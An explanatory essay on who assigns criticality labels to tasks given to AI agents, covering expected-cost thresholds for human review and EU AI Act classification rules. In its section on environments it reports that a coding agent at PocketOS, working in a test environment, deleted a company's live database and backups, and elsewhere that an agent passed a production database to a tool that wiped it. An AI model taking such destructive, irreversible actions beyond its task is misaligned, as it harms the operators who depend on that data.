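# Who decides how critical a task is before AI is allowed to do it, and what happens when the label is wrong

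## What a criticality label is and what depends on it

A criticality label classifies a task or system by the harm its failure could cause. The label determines which safeguards the task or system must have and how much a machine may do without a person. Engineers have long graded the control systems of vehicles and factory machines this way. Medical regulators classify devices by risk, and the EU AI Act puts heavy duties on systems it defines as high-risk. Companies now face the same problem when they give work to AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose steps and carry them out through other software.

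Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent for customer service, and the agent can pay refunds, change account records and edit the live order database. Somebody has to decide which of these actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises the builder to rate each tool the agent can use as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on whether the tool can change data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A high rating can trigger a pause for further checks or pass the decision to a person. The guide lists order cancellations, large refunds and payments as actions that need human oversight until the agent has proved reliable. It doesn't specify what counts as a large refund, so the retailer has to set the amount.

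### From the task to the safeguards

To label a task, the retailer first describes it, for example as "the agent corrects order records when a customer reports a mistake". Next, someone imagines how the agent could fail, such as by correcting the wrong customer's order, overwriting thousands of rows or deleting a whole table. Someone then judges how bad each failure would be and how likely it is. Deleting a table is a nuisance if last night's backup works and a disaster if there is no backup, and it can only happen if the agent's credentials allow deletion. Finally, someone uses these judgements to choose the label.

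The safeguards a task gets depend on its criticality label. *From risks to requirements* (Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues, 2015) explains that in industrial machinery, every significant hazard needs a requirement, then a design feature that meets it, then a procedure to validate that feature. The US military's system safety standard, which the paper also reviews, grades software by how much control it has, from autonomous down to no safety impact. The standard's five-level "software criticality index" determines how much effort engineers must spend on validation. For AI agents, guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent takes some actions alone, takes others and notifies a person, and waits for approval before taking the rest.

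A mistake in the label is hard to notice later in this sequence, because the people at those steps take the label as given. Suppose the retailer marks database edits as routine. The testers run the tests required for routine tools, and the tool passes. A supervisor samples the agent's work at the rate set for routine actions and finds nothing wrong in the sample. An auditor confirms that the tests and sampling took place. They have all done their jobs properly, but none of them was responsible for checking whether database edits are routine.

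A data loss in July 2026 shows the same thing happening inside a piece of software. Prisma is a toolkit that developers use to manage databases. As Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains, earlier versions rehearsed changes on a second, disposable "shadow" database, which the tool wiped at the start of every run without asking. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, a developer reported that a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 had supplied the address of his live database as the shadow one. Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer had given the agent access to the live system, and he later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The wiping step worked as its designers intended. The error lay in treating a live database as disposable, and no later step checked for it. (Madden writes for Prisma's maker and is promoting a version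 that has no shadow database, but the flaw he describes is in his own company's earlier product.)

It is hard to say how often failures start with a wrong label. Malm and colleagues cite a 1999 study which found that 40% of the faults behind incidents with programmable electronic systems arose while people were specifying the safety requirements. That figure covers all specification mistakes, so wrong labels can account for only part of it.

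### Two kinds of error

Under-classification means giving a task a lower label than its possible harm warrants. If a retailer labels database edits as routine, it saves reviewers' time, but an edit that destroys the order history could go through without review. Customers, who had no say in the label, may bear part of that loss.

Over-classification means giving a task a higher label than its possible harm warrants. If a clerk must approve every corrected postcode, each approval takes little effort, but the approvals never stop. In engineering, over-classification can be expensive. Malm and colleagues surveyed specialists in Finland, Sweden and Norway, mostly in the machinery sector, about safety integrity levels (SILs), which grade how reliable a protective function must be. On average, the respondents put the extra cost of developing a control system from SIL 1 to SIL 2 at about 80%, and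 that of turning a standard system into a safety system at about 120%. These are estimates from around 60 people, and for the step from SIL 1 to SIL 2 the answers were spread fairly evenly from almost nothing to a tripling of the cost, so they are better evidence that the work is expensive than of any exact figure.

Needless approvals also use up attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many prompts start to click approve by reflex. That makes over-classification less safe than it looks. A clerk who has waved through two hundred postcodes since lunch may wave through the database deletion as well. (The same paper uses the two terms the other way round, with "over-classification" for letting dangerous actions through.)

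### When a high label is worth its cost

Since both errors cost something, the choice between them can be written as a comparison. Let p be the probability that the task is critical, L the loss from giving a critical task too little protection, and C the cost of protecting a task that did not need it. The high label is the cheaper choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

or, after rearranging, when p is greater than 1 / (1 + L/C). The larger the loss is compared with the cost of protection, the less likely a critical case has to be before the high label pays.

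Medical decision theory has the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, which applies when a doctor is unsure whether a patient has a disease. Treatment brings a net benefit B if the patient is ill and a net harm H if the patient is well. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + B/H), the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. In the retailer's case, a critical action corresponds to the disease and a human check to the treatment. According to the paper, doctors have not used the model widely because its thresholds have seemed implausibly different from those seen in practice.

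The retailer can get a rough estimate of p from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In a sample of 998,481 actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If the retailer counts an irreversible database edit as critical and uses that figure, p is 0.008. Suppose that one irreversible edit in fifty is a mistake that a reviewer would catch, and that each such mistake costs $25,000. Leaving an irreversible edit unchecked then costs $500 on average. Suppose also that a needless review costs $2 in clerk's time.

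The left side of the comparison is 0.008 × $500, or $4.00 per edit. The right side is 0.992 × $2, or $1.98. The retailer should label database edits high and have a person check them, even though 992 checks in every thousand will turn out to be unnecessary. (Strictly, L should be net of the $2 that the useful checks also cost, which hardly changes the result.)

This answer could easily change, though. If one irreversible edit in two hundred is a mistake, instead of one in fifty, L falls to $125, the left side falls to $1.00, and the routine label becomes the better choice. Few companies will have measured that rate before they start using an agent. The 0.8% is also uncertain, because a Claude model classified each action without seeing the sequence around it, and nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, which a service desk doesn't do.

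The retailer's definition of "critical" can also introduce an error. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the classic threshold holds only if the probability and the outcomes are independent. When doctors define a disease by the very event that treatment should prevent, they count that event twice. A retailer risks counting the loss twice if it defines a critical edit as "one that loses a lot of money" and then multiplies the probability of such an edit by the money lost. In the example above, irreversibility defines the critical case, and money is counted only in L.

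An agent can apply the same reasoning to its own uncertainty. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that an agent should act alone only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − a/e, where a is the loss from asking a person and e is the loss from an error. If an error is four times as bad as asking, the agent should act when it is at least 75% sure and ask otherwise. The paper also tests eight language models without giving them these losses. GPT-5-mini tended to act alone once the stated accuracy passed about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano held back until about 91%. Unless someone specifies the losses, the threshold will depend on which model happens to be used.

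These rules all treat each action separately, but agents often build one action on another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for errors that spread through later unreviewed actions. Without that term, the best policy is to review every action if the expected harm of one unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise to review none. With the term, reviewing only some of the actions can have the lowest total cost. In one of the paper's examples, the harm per action is about a third of the review cost, and the best policy is still to review about a fifth of the actions. For the retailer, this means that even actions labeled routine may still warrant some checks.

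### What the label attaches to

So far the label has applied to "database edits", but the retailer could attach a label at several levels, and the level affects the result.

A criticality label can cover a whole product. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) gives a typical transaction agent, which handles purchases, payments and claims, an average score of 1.25 across the framework's risk dimensions and places it in "Tier 2: Medium Risk". The EU AI Act's high-risk category likewise applies to a system and the purpose its maker states for it. A product label is simple to record and enforce, but it would give a single grade to an agent that mostly looks up delivery dates and can also empty a database.

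A task label is narrower, so "handle a refund" and "update an address" can carry different grades. But a single refund includes reading the order, checking the policy, sending the money and emailing the customer, and only some of those steps are hard to undo.

Some schemes label single actions rather than whole products. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action, mainly by reversibility, from reading data up to creating further agents. Looking at actions alone, it ranks a fully autonomous agent that can only read as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. Labelling the two products by autonomy would reverse that order. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for how agents contact people, marks irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or transferring funds, in advance as needing approval.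 AWS suggests as a baseline that reads run freely, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. Action labels can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that several agents working together can carry out a composite action that none of them could perform alone.

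How critical a task is also depends on the environment it runs in. Deleting a table is routine in a test copy but an emergency on the live system. Many teams therefore let agents act freely in testing, which is sensible as long as the agent cannot affect anything outside the test environment. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives the founder's account of an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent on a routine job in the test environment ran into an obstacle and ended up deleting the live database and its backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that the access tokens had broad permissions across environments, and that the hosting company's interface let one call erase a volume and its backups without confirmation. "Routine"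 was the wrong label for the job because those tokens let the agent change more than the test copy.

### Who might assign it

There are five main candidates for assigner, the party or mechanism that decides the label. The builder or operator can choose it. The retailer knows its own database best, but it also pays for every review that a high label requires. A legislature can list high-risk uses in advance, regardless of how the retailer rates its own case. An outside assessor can examine the system and set or confirm the label, as independent bodies do for many medical devices before sale in the EU. The label can also come from a calculation, in which engineers enter the frequency of a hazard and the failure rates of existing safeguards to get a grade. Or software can assign it at run time, judging each refund or database command as the agent proposes it.

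The case for each possible assigner depends on four questions of fact. Would two assigners give the same refund tool the same label? Does whoever chooses the label benefit from setting it low, or from setting it high to be safe? How much damage does a wrong label do in practice, given that other safeguards may catch the failure? And does anyone find and correct the mistake before it causes harm?

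## The case for letting the builder or operator decide

In their guidance for AI agents, OpenAI and AWS leave it to the company that builds or runs an agent to label how critical its tasks are, an arrangement known as self-classification. The EU AI Act also relies on self-classification. Legislators wrote the list of high-risk uses, but the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, decides whether its own product is covered by the list.

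### What the maker knows

The retailer knows the state of its backups and its agent's permissions. An outside reviewer would have to ask the retailer and rely on its answers.

The right label can also depend on facts that aren't visible in the software. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an employment agency's system that ranks jobseekers for vacancies is high-risk. A tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker falls outside the Act's recruitment category if the jobseeker runs it and alone sees the results. The matching code could be much the same in both, so someone who inspected only the code couldn't choose between the two labels, but the company selling the software would know who its customers are.

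Timing is another reason to let the maker decide. The provider has to choose the label before the product goes on sale, when it has no users and no record of failures. The product also changes after release. The retailer might give its agent a new tool on Monday and wider permissions on Thursday, so if a reviewer needed a month, the rating would always be out of date.

Then there is the number of products. Software that schedules job interviews and software that emails applicants to acknowledge their applications both operate in recruitment, and the Commission treats both as exempt from the high-risk label. If every such product needed an outside decision, reviewers would spend much of their time on calendars and form letters. The EU has also struggled to get its outside reviewers and their rulebooks ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated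 in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk AI. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Member states were late in designating authorities and assessment bodies too. A rule that nobody could sell an AI product until an outside body had labelled it would have left companies waiting for bodies that did not yet exist. (This is an argument about capacity, and governments could answer it by paying for more.)

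The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, drew on 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025, another 513 that autumn, and 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized firms. The Commission reports broad agreement on the need for "a simplified application of some of the digital rules", but some disagreement over the more specific measures. This gives only limited support to self-classification, because the consultations also covered data and cybersecurity law, and the summary shows that respondents wanted cheaper compliance, not that they wanted to choose their own labels.

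The argument from knowledge is strongest when one company both builds and runs the system. When two companies are involved, each knows only part of what matters. Prisma's makers, for example, could not have known that a developer's agent had given their toolkit the address of a live database. The AI Act mostly leaves the decision to the builder. The deployer, the company that uses the system in its work, normally inherits that decision.

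### How Article 6 works

Article 6 of the Act requires a provider to use a legal test, rather than its own impression of the danger, to decide whether its product is high-risk. A product can meet that test in two ways.

The product route covers AI that is itself a product regulated by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI for robot-assisted surgery as an example. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and narrowed this route. AI used only for purposes such as convenience or better performance, with no bearing on safety, doesn't count as a safety component. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does count, even if the maker sells it as a convenience. The regulation also moved machinery out of the Act's main product list, and the Commission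 must write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

The second route is a list of uses, Annex III, which spans eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only the specific uses named under each heading are high-risk. The retailer's refund agent doesn't seem to match any of them, although it could destroy the order history. The legal label concerns people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so the retailer may have good reason to label an action high in a product that isn't high-risk under the Act.

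Adding human oversight doesn't take a system off the high-risk list. The European Commission reasons in its draft guidelines that human involvement can't change what a system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from a high-risk label, so a provider can't use it to avoid the label.

A provider can still avoid the label for a system with a listed use if any one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3) applies. Lawmakers argued over these exceptions in 2023.

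Two of the exceptions cover the paperwork around a decision. One is for a "narrow procedural task", such as turning documents into structured data, spotting duplicates or sorting school applications by the grade applied for. The other is for preparatory tasks done before the assessment begins, such as indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions. Neither exception covers evaluation. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt, but not if it marks some documents as less useful than others or suggests what the official should do next.

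The remaining exceptions cover work that people have already finished. AI may improve the result, for instance by polishing a text or flagging contradictions in it, as long as it doesn't produce a materially different answer. It may also look for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grading, but it mustn't replace or influence the original assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter again.

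A provider that meets one of these conditions doesn't have to show separately that its product is low-risk, though the Commission accepts in the draft that "certain risks might remain". The conditions are probably the best reply to the complaint that self-classification lets companies grade themselves, because the provider answers questions about what the product does, and its own opinion of the danger matters little. The Commission also wants providers to read the exceptions narrowly and claim them only for systems that don't materially influence the outcome of a decision.

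A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exceptions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, health or reliability. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it does not have to involve any prediction or judgement about them. A system that checks past hiring decisions for bias can be exempt if it works on anonymised records, but it is high-risk if it evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made those decisions.

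A provider can't avoid the test by splitting a product into parts that each look harmless. If the combined output of several components materially influences a decision about an individual, the Commission would assess them as one system. It applies the same reasoning to AI agents that coordinate their actions.

### One hiring tool, two descriptions

Suppose a company sells software that uses a language model to pick out each applicant's education, past jobs and skills from their CV, and recruiters use the results when filling a vacancy. With the same underlying model, the company could build and sell this as a database, or it could add a ranking and sell it as a way to find the best applicants.

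| Step in the test | "Organises CVs in a searchable database" | "Finds the best candidates for each vacancy" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the product route apply? | No | No |
| Is its purpose a listed use? | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment |
| Does an exception fit? | Yes, the task is clerical | No, it evaluates applicants |
| Does it profile people? | No, it records what the CV contains | Yes, it judges their suitability |
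| Label | Not high-risk | High-risk |

The European Commission considers close equivalents of both in its draft guidelines. It exempts software that organises CVs into a searchable database for recruiters, because the function is limited and has no material effect on who gets the job. (The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. Either exception would give the same label.) A tool that produces a list such as "top 5 candidates" is high-risk, even if recruiters can overrule it, because they use its rankings as a main input.

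A provider can't make a high-risk product exempt just by rewording the brochure. If the database ranks applicants whenever a recruiter presses a button, it is a ranking tool and the provider has to describe it as one. But a small change to the product itself can be enough, and the line is hard to place. In another example, the Commission classifies as high-risk a tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and returns a shortlist of matching people from job sites and CV databases. Yet a recruiter who searches the exempt database for applicants with five years' experience will also get a list of matching people.

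Perhaps the difference is that the recruiter applies the filter in the database, while the model selects the candidates in the sourcing tool. That distinction is less clear once the database has a search box that accepts plain-language requests. A provider could argue for either label in good faith, and the provider decides which one applies. The Commission's general *AI Act* page doesn't help much, since it just lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" among the high-risk uses.

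The high-risk label brings duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight, which neither the provider nor the employer who buys the tool has to meet if the product is exempt. Before selling an exempt product, the provider must still record what it is for, which listed use it matches, which exception applies and why, and why it doesn't profile anyone. Authorities can ask for that record and overturn the exemption if they disagree.

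### How much the description can do

Nearly every step of the test depends on the system's "intended purpose". The European Commission explains in the general part of its draft that this is the use the provider itself specifies in instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. By definition, it excludes reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the intended purpose doesn't include a listed use, the system can't be high-risk by the list route, whatever a customer later does with it.

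Providers may be tempted to understate what their products are for, so the Commission looks at all of a provider's materials together. Some products, such as general assistants, have no particular purpose. If the provider presents such a product as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose and the product as high-risk, especially where the uses are feasible and foreseeable given what the product can do.

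A disclaimer that limits how a system may be used has to be clear, concrete and consistent with all the other materials. If an office assistant's terms of service forbid its use in recruitment, but its advertisements show a personnel manager using it to pick applicants for interview, the prohibition would be insufficient in the Commission's view, because the overall presentation promotes the excluded use.

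This makes self-classification easier to defend, because a rival or a journalist can compare a company's advertisements with its terms of service without seeing the code. It is harder for makers of general-purpose products. They can either exclude recruitment, credit scoring and the other listed uses everywhere they describe the product, and give up those customers, or take on high-risk duties for uses that few of their customers may want.

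Sometimes the operator becomes the one who assigns the label. If a company takes an assistant that its provider has not classified as high-risk and repurposes it to rank job applicants, the company can become subject to the provider's duties. Under the Act as amended by the European Union in 2026, the original provider must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. So a disclaimer can limit what the provider owes the company, even though it may not be enough to keep the provider's own product out of the high-risk category.

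All this guidance is provisional. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, although the Act had required the guidelines by 2 February, as *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy, 2026) notes. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. In early December 2026 the Commission's page for the guidelines still had only the May draft, and there was no sign that it had adopted a final text. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it will need to document a well-argued case.

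### The dispute over registration

As first passed, the Act also required providers that exempted themselves to register the product in a public EU database, so that anyone could see who had claimed an exception.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop this requirement to reduce the burden on providers that had concluded their systems were not high-risk because, in its words, they were "only used for narrow or procedural tasks". It estimated that the whole package of amendments would save between €297 million and €433 million, but did not give a separate figure for registration in its explanatory memorandum. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing.

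The Commission's reasoning assumes that the providers have labelled their products correctly. If they have, registration only adds paperwork for harmless software. But the register was meant to make exempted products traceable, including any that don't deserve the exemption, and the burden on correctly labelled products is not evidence of how many are mislabelled.

In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that the change would weaken accountability and create "an undesirable incentive for providers to unduly claim exemptions" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary of their joint opinion, they also worried that deployers would find it harder to check a product before buying it. Their warning about incentives is a plausible prediction, but nobody could test it against a record of exemption claims because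 the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

In Regulation 2026/1744, the European Parliament and the member states kept the registration requirement for AI systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, but reduced the information providers must submit. The regulation describes registration of these systems as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", while calling for simpler and more proportionate requirements. Providers no longer have to list the member states where the product is available or submit a short summary of their grounds for treating it as not high-risk.

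The data protection bodies won on the main point, since a provider can't exempt itself in secret. But the second deletion is short but important, because the public entry will give the product's intended purpose and the exception the provider relies on, without explaining why the exception fits. That explanation will stay in the provider's own file, which national authorities can request. The Commission's draft guidelines encourage deployers to check the database before they buy. An employer who looks up the CV tool will see that its maker claimed a narrow procedural task, but will have to ask the maker why a search that returns a list of suitable people counts as one.

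### When the duties apply

Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply to systems on the Annex III list, including hiring tools, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI covered by the product route from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Union says it postponed them because the standards and the appointment of national authorities were late.

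A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A CV-ranking tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the duties for years, although few software companies leave a product unchanged for that long. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

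The delay also means that self-classification under Article 6 has no track record. The arguments about the maker's knowledge and the shortage of reviewers are reasonable, but nobody knows yet how many providers will claim an exception or how many of those claims will be right.

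## The case for fixing the labels in law

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a company assesses whether its own product is high-risk, and it would bear the cost of that label. A legislature could remove that choice by listing the critical uses and labelling all software sold for them high-risk, however harmless the seller thought it was. The European Commission proposed this rule in 2021, and 118 civil society groups campaigned to keep it in 2023.

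One argument for the rule is that lawmakers have a better claim than companies to decide how much harm other people should risk, because voters can remove lawmakers. A stricter label for hiring software protects applicants but costs employers and software makers money, and no measurement can settle how much protection is worth how much money. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) interprets the Act's risk levels as this kind of balancing decision. On this reading, lawmakers weighed possible harm to people's rights against the purposes the AI serves, and then against the burden of regulating it. A retailer is entitled to risk its own money on unchecked refunds, but it has a much weaker claim to decide how much unfair treatment job applicants should put up with.

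A list is also more predictable. A software maker can look up its product before building it, and a buyer or a rejected applicant can read the same entry. A list treats rivals equally, too. If two companies sell equivalent ranking tools and each labels its own, the more cautious one takes on the high-risk duties and the other can undercut it. Gasiola and colleagues describe a related danger they call "risk hacking", in which a provider that may choose how to calculate risk can choose a method that gives a low label.

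Lawmakers didn't publish a calculation either. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's documents, from its 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines. The list therefore rests on political judgement. That fits the argument from authority, but it makes it hard to check whether a particular entry belongs on the list.

### How the EU built its list

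Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, often classifies a system by who uses it and on whom, as well as by what it does. Software that evaluates the reliability of evidence is on the list if police use it in a criminal investigation, but not if a retailer uses it to check a refund claim.

The eight areas stayed much the same between the Commission's proposal of April 2021 and the law of 2024, but lawmakers changed many of the uses listed under them.

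| Area | 2021 proposal | Main changes in the 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance | Added emotion recognition and sorting people by sensitive traits |
| Critical infrastructure | Road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity | Added critical digital infrastructure |
| Education | Admissions and assessment | Added detection of cheating in tests |
| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scoring, emergency dispatch | Added life and health insurance; took out fraud detection |
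| Law enforcement | Included deepfake detection and crime analytics | Dropped both |
| Migration | Included checks on whether travel documents are genuine | Dropped these checks |
| Justice and democracy | Help for judges with facts and law | Added systems meant to influence elections or voting |

The list grew in most areas and shrank in policing and border work. Lawmakers also banned some practices outright, including most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

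In 2021 the Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk. People still quote that range, but it describes the original proposal. Lawmakers have since added uses to the high-risk list, which raises the share, and exceptions to what had been an automatic label, which lower it.

### The 2023 fight over exceptions

The automatic rule would have given software that spots duplicate job applications the same label as software that ranks the applicants. Both of the EU's lawmaking bodies wanted to exempt such tools. According to Access Now's *Joint statement*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed to exclude systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament wanted the label to apply only if a system posed a "significant risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Parliament's version, a provider that saw no such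 risk had to notify a national authority, which had three months to respond.

On 7 September 2023, Access Now, the consumer organisation BEUC, European Digital Rights and 115 other groups called on lawmakers to restore the original rule (BEUC, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, 2023). They objected that the change would let companies decide whether the law applied to them. They predicted that countries would interpret "high-risk" differently, that authorities would lack the staff to check companies' assessments, and that unscrupulous developers would gain an advantage over responsible ones. They also blamed the change on lobbying by large technology companies, but cited no evidence.

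Their complaint that companies would decide "unilaterally" described the Council's text more accurately than Parliament's, which gave an authority three months to respond to a company's notification. That is at least a check, though a weak one if nobody there has time to read the notifications.

Before talks in early October, the Council of the EU (2023) considered a compromise that combined the two approaches: systems on the list would be high-risk by default, unless they exceptionally posed no significant risk. Parliament's Legal Service then criticised the exceptions, as Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act* reports. It did so in an informal "non-paper" dated 13 October, which news reports called a legal opinion. Schmalenberger (2023) describes requesting a copy under the EU's rules on access to documents in *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*. Parliament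 replied that the Legal Service had issued no formal opinion, and then published the non-paper.

The European Parliament's lead negotiators kept the exceptions anyway. By 26 October the negotiators had agreed on wording for Article 6, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023).

The final law has the four exceptions but leaves out the notice to an authority and the three-month wait that Parliament had proposed. The campaigners lost on the main point, since the provider still makes the first decision. They did get a firm rule against exempting systems that profile people.

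### Two objections to a fixed list

Lawmakers bargain over lists, so entries can be added or dropped for reasons unrelated to danger. In 2023, members of the European Parliament agreed to add the systems that recommend content on very large online platforms, Agence Europe reported. The final law omits them, although they had hardly become safer. The insurance entry also looks like a compromise, because it covers life and health insurance but not motor or home insurance.

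Supporters of lists can reply that bargaining is how a democracy settles conflicts of interest. A company's sales staff and lawyers may bargain over a label too, and outsiders never hear about it. That is fair, but the EU's negotiators also did much of their work in private. The Council's compromise paper was marked for restricted distribution, and the lawyers' note became public only after someone asked for it.

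The other complaint is that a list covers harmless products. The exceptions were meant to address this, but a legislature can instead write narrower entries, which give providers no discretion. The EU did this in several places. The biometric entry leaves out systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, and the credit-scoring entry leaves out fraud detection. These limits apply to every provider. But lawmakers have to think of each harmless case in advance, and they will miss some.

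### Keeping the list up to date

Lists also become outdated, so the Act has a procedure for changing Annex III. Article 7 lets the Commission add or modify uses through delegated acts, rules that it adopts itself and that take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. A new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection.

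Under Article 112, the Commission must assess the need for changes once a year. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether the areas need to change. Any change to the areas, including adding a new one, requires new legislation.

The European Commission's first annual review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026), proposed no change to Annex III. It was published almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. Many member states had told the Commission that they saw no need for changes, or that it was too early to judge because the high-risk duties did not yet apply. In a public consultation with 547 responses, about 20% of respondents suggested additions. The Commission described a substantial number of the others as satisfied with the list, but that number included everyone who had skipped the question.

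The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents that the OECD had collected from public sources, mainly news stories, between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half were outside the Act's scope or already covered by other EU law. About 30% deserved a closer look, and a third of those, roughly 380, probably belonged to one of Annex III's eight areas. Many matched a listed use, such as CV scanning or an algorithm that wrongly flagged people on housing benefit for fraud. But a "considerable number" belonged to a listed area without clearly matching any use in it, and many of these involved political disinformation.

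These figures are rough, and the Commission gave few exact proportions, because the database summaries were often too short to classify an incident with confidence. Still, the figures suggest that the list was already incomplete before its duties applied to anyone.

Respondents named other gaps, including software that screens tenants, AI used in debt collection, and chatbots that offer companionship or emotional support. The Commission concluded that most self-help chatbots don't fit any current entry, although some are medical devices and the most harmful may already be illegal. It decided to monitor all these uses and collect more evidence.

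Waiting for evidence is reasonable in a regulatory system's first years, but the Act will produce less evidence about uses left off the high-risk list than about those on it. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. A company that sells tenant-screening software has no such duty while its product is off the list, so the Commission will depend on journalists, complaints and its own research to find out whether the omission matters.

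General-purpose agents are a harder case. Online retail isn't one of the eight areas, so the Commission couldn't add the retailer's refund agent under Article 7. Where the Act does cover an agent, the label depends on the sector it works in, but much of the danger comes from what it has permission to do. A legislature could instead list actions, such as deleting live data without approval, but the same rule would then have to cover companies with good backups and companies with none.

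Lawmakers can pass new legislation quickly when the harm is obvious and few people defend it. The Commission proposed its amendments to the Act in November 2025, and during the negotiations lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. After the provisional deal in May 2026, Arba Kokalari, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, said that "politics can move just as quickly as technology". The amended law was in the Official Journal by July.

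### Which safety components count

In the same 2026 amendments, lawmakers narrowed the high-risk label for AI in regulated products such as lifts, toys and gas appliances by redefining "safety component". The 2024 definition covered any component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property, but it didn't explain what a safety function was. The European Union said this left providers unsure and risked extending the label further than the danger justified.

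Under the new definition, a function is a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The definition excludes comfort and efficiency features unless their failure would be dangerous. AI is also no longer high-risk just because the product it is part of needs outside assessment for something like radio interference.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, which predate the final amendment but apply the same two tests, contrast two uses of AI in the home. In the first, a manufacturer adds AI to a gas appliance to make combustion more efficient. Its purpose is to save energy, which isn't a safety function, but it is still a safety component if a fault in it could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. In the second, AI learns a household's routine and schedules the heating to save energy. It is not a safety component if a fault would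 only make the house uncomfortable or the bill higher, but it is one if a heating failure could endanger someone's health.

The amendment is therefore narrower in effect than its list of excluded purposes suggests. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) warns its clients that calling a component a "performance optimiser" won't avoid the label if a realistic failure creates a physical hazard. (One point is unclear. The new paragraph on dangerous failures mentions health and safety but leaves out property, which the definition includes. An optimiser that could wreck equipment without hurting anyone might get either label.)

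Even here, the manufacturer has considerable influence over the label. It states the intended purpose, so it largely controls the first test. It has less control over the second, which depends on how the product is built and how it can fail, but its engineers will usually be the first to analyse those failures. Critics have also objected to the amendments more generally. MLex's *EU AI simplification package risks 'loophole' in AI Act scope* reports that consumer, healthcare and civil society groups wrote to urge EU commissioners to preserve the Act's scope.

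### Colorado's list of decisions

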